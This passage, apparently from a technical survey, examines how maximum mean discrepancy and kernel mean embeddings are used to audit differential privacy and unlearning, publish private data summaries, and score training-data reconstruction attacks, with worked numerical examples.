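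The table does not include an MMD test, but another experiment in the paper tests the MMD on rare outputs. It compared a smoothly decaying distribution with a copy that had a narrow extra peak, using 1,000 samples from each. The MMD test had low power when the peak was small. A peak with 1% of the probability adds at most 0.014 to the MMD, while chance alone produces about 0.03 at this sample size if the average kernel value between samples is 0.5. DrMMD, a variant of MMD with a reshaped kernel that approximates a divergence based on the ratio of the densities, gave the most powerful single test at every peak size.

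Many researchers use the same inequality to define successful unlearning, with a model retrained without the forgotten records as the reference. The paper found that a sensitive test can reject a model for reasons unrelated to the forgotten records. With ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test rejected a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images because it had been trained for half as many steps. The paper therefore uses an MMD test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the original model or to the retrained one. That test accepted both retrained models and one of four simple unlearning methods.

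### Why a sample MMD is not a confidence bound

Solving the inequality for ε when δ = 0 turns an MMD into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln( (√2 + MMD) / (√2 − MMD) ).

*Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the practice of putting the MMD between two samples into this formula and reporting the result. It used a slightly looser formula and simulated procedures whose real ε was known. Each procedure added noise to one of 400 vectors, each with 512 entries.

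When the real ε was zero, the reported value was positive in 47% of 720 cases. This is expected, because the reported value was based on the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, with negative estimates replaced by zero. When the real ε was between 0 and 1, the reported value exceeded it in 18 of 3,060 cases, once by a factor of 1.95. Most errors were underestimates. When the real ε was nonzero, the median reported value was about a thousandth of it, and the tighter formula above raised the reported value only slightly.

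The remedy is to allow for sampling error before using the formula. With 1,000 outputs from each dataset, the general error margin of Gretton and colleagues is about 0.25 at 95% confidence. A sample MMD of 0.3 would give ε ≥ 0.43 if put straight into the formula, but subtracting the margin first leaves 0.05, which gives ε ≥ 0.07. This correction is valid only if the auditor chose the bandwidth and the pair of datasets without looking at these outputs. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues chose the bandwidth from the same outputs, as is common, and for face images reported the largest value among 500 pairs, which makes an overestimate more likely.

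One recommended method is to choose a classifier and its threshold on one part of the outputs, then measure its two error rates once on the rest. Upper confidence limits on the error rates then give a lower bound on ε. In 14,400 simulated comparisons, this bound never exceeded the true ε, but it was often zero. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes gives a weak bound when there are few outputs. After a correction for testing 40 pairs at once, the bound is zero with 10 test outputs from each dataset and only 1.28 with 30. The sequential test also separates choosing from testing, one step at a time, because it evaluates each pair of outputs with a function chosen from earlier pairs.

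### Publishing a mean embedding with noise

Kernel mean embeddings can also help a data owner protect records. In *Differentially Private Database Release via Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Balog, Tolstikhin and Schölkopf (2018) consider an owner who wants to publish something that lets others calculate statistics the owner did not anticipate. The mean embedding of the records is a good candidate because it determines the average, over the records, of every function in the kernel's Hilbert space.

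Differential privacy requires noise in proportion to the effect of one record. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, every feature vector has length at most one. Replacing record x by x′ among N records therefore moves the mean embedding by

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / N ≤ 2/N.

The standard recipe for Gaussian noise then sets the variance for each entry of the embedding at

8 ln(1.25/δ) / (N²ε²).

For 10,000 records, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.002. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of features, so it is about 0.02 for 100 features and 0.06 for 1,000. For comparison, the embedding of 10,000 records typically differs from that of their population by at most about 0.01.

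A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and adding independent noise to all of them would give a vector of infinite norm. Balog and colleagues avoid this in two ways. The first method picks synthetic records without looking at the data, projects the mean embedding onto the span of their feature vectors, adds noise there, and publishes the records with the resulting weights. The second replaces the kernel with a finite number of random features, adds noise to their average, and searches for weighted records whose embedding matches the noisy average. This search is the same as a reconstruction attack, but it is harmless here because nothing computed from the noisy average alone can weaken the privacy guarantee.

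The owner must not use the private records to choose which weighted dataset to publish. Many weighted datasets can represent roughly the same embedding, including the private records themselves, and the added noise would not protect those records if the owner published them.

Adding privacy makes the embedding less accurate. Without privacy, its error shrinks like N^(−1/2) for N records. With random features and a perfect search, the proven rate is N^(−1/3), which for a million records means an error about ten times as large, ignoring constants. With synthetic records picked at random, the rate gets worse as records get longer. If the owner can publish a fixed share of the real records, reweighting them restores the N^(−1/2) rate.

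### Publishing a reduced embedding without noise

Some developers already publish embeddings without noise. In a "learnware" system, they upload trained models with short descriptions of the training data, so that users can find a suitable model without seeing those data. The description is a reduced kernel mean embedding, a set of m weighted synthetic records whose embedding is as close as possible to that of the n training records. Often m is about √n. Lei, Tan and Zhou analysed what such a description reveals about the training data in *On the Ability of Developers' Training Data Preservation of Learnware* (2024).

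They prove that, if the data come from a continuous distribution and m < n/2, synthetic records made with a Gaussian kernel almost never coincide exactly with training records. With the Laplace kernel, some always do. The case of a single synthetic record z shows why. The best z is the point with the highest average similarity to the training records. For the training records 0 and 1 and the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the average similarity is 0.68 at either record and 0.61 halfway between them, so the best z is a training record. The same happens for any set of numbers, because the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at each record. The Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak, and with σ = 1 the average similarity is 0.80 at either record and 0.88 halfway between them, so the best z is the midpoint.

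A synthetic record could differ from a real one only in the tenth decimal place, so a test for exact matches would miss some near copies. Lei and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that some synthetic record comes close to a real one. For single numbers, their bound shrinks like e^(−(n − 2m)), where n is the number of training records and m is the number of synthetic ones. This bound looks too optimistic. Lei and colleagues define "close" relative to the smallest gap between any two training records, which is about a millionth for 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. If 32 synthetic records fell without regard to the individual training records, the probability that at least one was within that distance of a training record would be about 6%, while the bound is of the order of e^(−936).

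Lei and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set. Their attacker works out every dataset that would produce the published description, picks one at random according to how plausible it is, and looks for the record in it. They bound the attacker's true positive rate minus false positive rate by a multiple of

(2dm)! / (dn − 2dm)!,

where d is the number of entries in a record, and conclude that the description is safe for m up to n/2. But the fraction is below one only when m is less than n/4. Guessing a dataset at random is also a weak strategy, because a plausible dataset will almost never contain one particular record exactly, whether or not that record was in the real training set.

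A better-informed attacker, who knows all the training records except one, can compute the description for each candidate for the last record and see which candidate reproduces the published description. Without noise, a match almost certainly identifies the record. Differential privacy is meant to protect against this kind of attacker, and a procedure without randomness cannot provide it unless its output ignores the data. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not guarantee differential privacy, and argue that noise would make the descriptions much less useful for finding models. That is plausible for small datasets. For 10,000 records, however, the noise that Balog and colleagues' formula requires on 100 features has a length of about 0.02, much smaller than the error of about 0.3 that Lei and colleagues' accuracy bound allows from compressing the data to 100 synthetic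 records.

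## Maximum mean discrepancy as a score for reconstruction quality

One way to score a reconstruction attack, for anyone who holds the training data, is to compute the MMD between that data and the attacker's candidates. Wen and colleagues review the scores commonly used for attacks on image models, and MMD is not among them. But it suits the attacker's goal as Wynne defines it, which allows for approximate recovery.

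### The attacker's MMD and the evaluator's MMD

Gradient-matching attacks minimise an MMD whose kernel compares records by the gradients they produce in the model under attack. To measure whether the candidates resemble the training records, an evaluator needs a kernel that does not depend on the model, such as a Gaussian kernel on the records.

The two values can differ widely. In the Bayesian model with an unknown mean, the training set {1, 2, 6} and the candidates {3, 3, 3} have an MMD of zero in the model's kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and each collection scaled to total weight one, their squared MMD is 0.97 out of a maximum of 2. The attack's final loss can therefore show whether the search matched the parameters, but it does not measure disclosure.

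The rest of this section uses the evaluator's kernel and scales both collections to total weight one. An evaluator would then report the attacker's estimate of N separately.

### Reasons to use it

With a suitable kernel, MMD falls gradually as candidates approach the training records, so it also measures partial recovery. In Wynne's example, an attacker who ends up with new pictures of cats and dogs gets a lower MMD than one who ends up with noise.

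MMD also doesn't require choosing which candidate to compare with which training record. Suppose the training records are 0 and 3 and the candidates are 2 and 7. Pairing the closest points first, as Loo and colleagues do, gives an average squared error of 25. The pairing with the smallest total error gives an average of 10. Comparing each training record with its nearest candidate gives 2.5, because 2 is the nearest candidate to both. MMD uses every pair, so the only choice is the kernel.

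Scores that count recovered records are hard to compare when attackers submit different numbers of candidates. Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, attacked models whose output is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training record. They counted an image as recovered if it and some candidate were each other's nearest neighbours. For models trained on 500 images, they report recovery rates of 83.3% with 300 candidates and 81.2% with 500. The first rate appears to be a share of the 300 candidates, which would mean 250 recovered images, compared with 406 for the larger attack. MMD handles unequal numbers of candidates directly, although the noise floor is higher for the attacker with fewer.

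### A better score for exposing nobody

An attacker who ignores the model and submits 100 fresh records from the population as a reconstruction of 100 training records gets a squared MMD at the noise floor. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and an average value of 0.5 between distinct records, that is 2(1 − 0.5)/100 = 0.01 on average.

Another attacker recovers 10 training records exactly and adds 90 points so odd that their kernel value with every other point is zero. The average kernel values are:

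- within the training set, (100 + 9,900 × 0.5)/10,000 = 0.505;
- within the candidates, (100 + 90 × 0.5)/10,000 = 0.0145;
- between the two, (10 + 990 × 0.5)/10,000 = 0.0505.

The squared MMD is 0.505 + 0.0145 − 2 × 0.0505, or about 0.42. The attacker who exposed ten people has a score 42 times worse than the one who exposed nobody.

The odd points cause most of this difference, but removing them does not solve the problem:

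| Candidates | Squared MMD | Candidates that are training records | Training records recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fresh records | 0.010 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 training records, 90 fresh ones | 0.009 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 training records only | 0.045 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 training records, 90 odd points | 0.419 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 copies of one training record | 0.495 | 100% | 1% |
| All 100 training records | 0 | 100% | 100% |

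An attacker who returns just ten real records scores worse than one who knows only the population, because ten records represent the population less well than a hundred do. If the attacker pads the ten with fresh records, the score is better than the population-only attacker's by 0.001. If the records vary evenly in 100 directions of the Hilbert space, population-only attackers' scores differ by about that much from draw to draw, so the ten exposures would be hard to notice.

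A narrower kernel can reverse the ranking. The attacker with the odd points beats the population-only attacker once the average kernel value between distinct records is below about 0.0024. But with a kernel that narrow, the squared MMD of 100 distinct candidates is close to 2(1 − r)/100, where r is the share of training records recovered, so the score counts exact copies and gives almost no credit for near misses. A kernel wide enough to credit partial recovery also raises the score of an attacker who knows only the population.

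### What the same problem looks like in a benchmark

Wen and colleagues use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is closely related to MMD. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means and covariances of these features in the two collections of images. An MMD with a degree-two polynomial kernel on the same features would compare the same quantities but combine them differently.

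Wen and colleagues attacked face classifiers trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs of celebrities. One attack, Revealer, searches only among images that a generator trained on other faces can produce. As the training set grew, Revealer's FID improved from 117 to 93, while the models memorised less. Wen and colleagues measure memorisation by how much more often a model labels a photograph correctly when that photograph is in its training set, and the average difference fell from 1.00 to 0.30.

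They then showed GPT-4o a training photograph with six reconstructions, one for each training-set size, and asked which was most similar. It chose the one from the smallest training set 33.5% of the time and the one from the largest 5.3% of the time. As the training set grew, FID improved while individual photographs became harder to recover. Part of the improvement in FID may come from sample size, since two samples from the same source look more alike as they get larger.

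Their remedy is to report FID together with two measures based on individual records. One is the average distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training record, and the other is coverage, the share of training records that are the nearest one to at least one reconstruction. Coverage is low when an attacker submits 100 copies of one record, but it doesn't measure how close the reconstructions are to their nearest records. On the smallest training set, an early attack called MI-Face had 100% coverage but an average structural similarity of 0.014, on a scale where identical images score 1.

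Wen and colleagues also require an attacker to return as many records as the training set contains, and to select them without looking at the training set. Several attacks described earlier fail the second condition, including the runs in which *No Prior, No Leakage* scored the five candidates closest to the training set.

### Pixels, perception and thresholds

Pixel distance is a poor measure of privacy harm. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) give the example of a photograph of a car. If the number plate is legible in the reconstruction, the owner has lost privacy even if the background is wrong. They measured both pixel error and a perceptual distance, which compares the features a neural network computes from the two images. They call the threshold for success a policy question that depends on the application.

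Perceptual scores can also mislead, because networks can respond strongly to images that people would not recognise. A common test of reconstructed faces checks whether a second classifier, trained on the same private data, assigns them to the right person. Wen and colleagues produced images that look like random noise and still pass with a confidence above 0.9. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) found that many reconstructions published as successes under this test look nothing like the person. An MMD computed on a network's features could have the same problem.

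Counting recovered records requires a threshold. When Barzilai and colleagues attacked a model with a neural tangent kernel, 23.2% of the training images had a mutual nearest neighbour among the candidates, but only 4.6% also met the usual standard of similarity. The threshold should also account for chance matches. Maciazek and Allison limited these to 1%, applying to reconstruction a practice from membership inference, where researchers often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

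Attacks often work on only a few people. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), Francis and Wagner cite a study of Netflix film ratings in which the researchers identified only 2 of 50 targets with high confidence. An average over all 50 might make the attack look harmless. Francis and Wagner therefore rank an attacker's guesses by confidence and report precision together with recall, the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess.

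### Bounds on reconstruction error

Differential privacy leads to a different kind of number, which limits every attack of a certain type before anyone has run one. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, consider an attacker who knows all the training records except one and tries to estimate it. If the record is a single number with a range of R, training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and the attacker's estimate is right on average, then the mean squared error is at least

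R² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, this is about 391, a typical error of almost 20 years. At the same ε, an attacker trying only to tell which of two candidate records was in the training set may be right up to 88% of the time. Balle and colleagues likewise found that values of ε too large to prevent membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction.

The figure of 20 years applies only to estimates that are right on average. If ages in the population have a standard deviation of 10 years, an attacker who always guesses the population's mean age has a mean squared error of about 100 without learning anything from the model. Guo and colleagues' full theorem also covers such biased guesses, but its bound is lower for them. As with MMD, the number is hard to interpret without knowing how well a guess based on the population would do.

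### Three comparisons to report with an MMD

The first is an attacker who knows the population but not the model. The US census shows how much comparison with such an attacker can change a conclusion. Francis and Wagner recount that a Census Bureau researcher announced in 2019 that an attack on published tables from the 2010 census could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population. Two years later, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper obtained similar results by assigning people attributes at random from national statistics.

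*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) objects that this baseline was flawed too, because it did not match records one to one. Someone who guessed "50-year-old woman" ten times for a block with one such resident would get credit for ten matches. A baseline attack must therefore be scored by the same rule as the real attack. MMD meets this condition easily, since repeated guesses add weight at one point and raise the distance.

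The baseline should also be as well informed as the population data allow. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) computes the probability that a claim about a census block would be true if the block's residents were drawn at random from the surrounding area. If 1% of people in the area have a certain combination of attributes, a block of 50 people has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) uses the most common race and ethnicity in each block as its baseline guess.

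The second comparison uses a held-out sample, meaning records from the same population that were not used in training. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applies it to synthetic tables. The attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the synthetic table to predict their income bracket. On tables from a statistical generator called Synthpop, the attack scored 72.1 for people outside the training data and 73.7 for people in it. On tables from a diffusion model called TabDDPM, it scored 72.9 and 86.4. Only TabDDPM had memorised individuals to any great extent, which would not have been clear from the scores for people outside the training data alone.

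An evaluator can do the same with MMD by computing the candidates' squared MMD to the training set and to a held-out set of equal size n. If κ is the average kernel value between distinct records, the held-out value is larger on average by

2p(1 − κ)/n,

where p is the share of candidates that are exact copies of training records. This assumes that the other candidates are no more similar to one set than to the other. Dividing the difference by the noise floor, 2(1 − κ)/n, gives p. In the example, the difference is 0 for the population-only attacker and 0.001 for both attackers who mixed ten real records with other points, so the odd points no longer matter. With only 100 records, however, chance differences between the training set and the held-out set may well exceed 0.001.

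The third comparison is record by record, because an average can hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose one of the 100 training records is so unusual that its kernel value with all the others is zero. If an attacker with 100 fresh, ordinary records replaces one of them with an exact copy of this record, the squared MMD falls only from 0.0101 to 0.0099. Golob and colleagues found that the diffusion model's leakage mainly affected people with rare combinations of attributes, while differentially private generators spread the risk evenly. An evaluator could measure the distance from each training record to its nearest candidate and compare these distances with the same distances for held-out records. Whether a close match harms anyone depends on what it contains. Domingo-Ferrer distinguishes linking a record to a person from learning a confidential fact about them, and either can happen without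 the other.

### When a published score is itself a leak

Companies that sell synthetic data often certify a dataset as private by checking that its records are no closer to the training data than held-out records are. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) constructed datasets that pass these checks and still expose people. One is an exact copy of the held-out data, which are also private. Another contains every outlier in the training set, very slightly altered, and so many copies of one harmless point that the overall statistics look safe.

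They also attacked the checks. An attacker who may submit any dataset and see its scores can submit one with and without a particular person's record, and tell from the change in scores whether that person was in the training data. By repeating such queries, they recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in their test datasets. Training the generator with differential privacy did not help, because the scores were computed from the training data without added noise.

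An exact MMD score has the same weakness. If the attacker submits a single point z, the squared MMD is

‖μ_X‖² + k(z, z) − 2 × (average of k(xᵢ, z) over the training set).

With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) is 1, and the cross term is almost zero when z is far from all the data, so querying such a point reveals ‖μ_X‖². Each further query gives the training set's average similarity to a point the attacker chooses. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, for this kind of function, slightly more than N(d + 2) random queries are almost certain to determine all N training records of d entries each, provided the attacker finds a perfect fit. For 100 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 307,000 queries. An evaluator who publishes one rounded score for one attack reveals very little, but a service that scores any dataset a user submits could reveal the training set.
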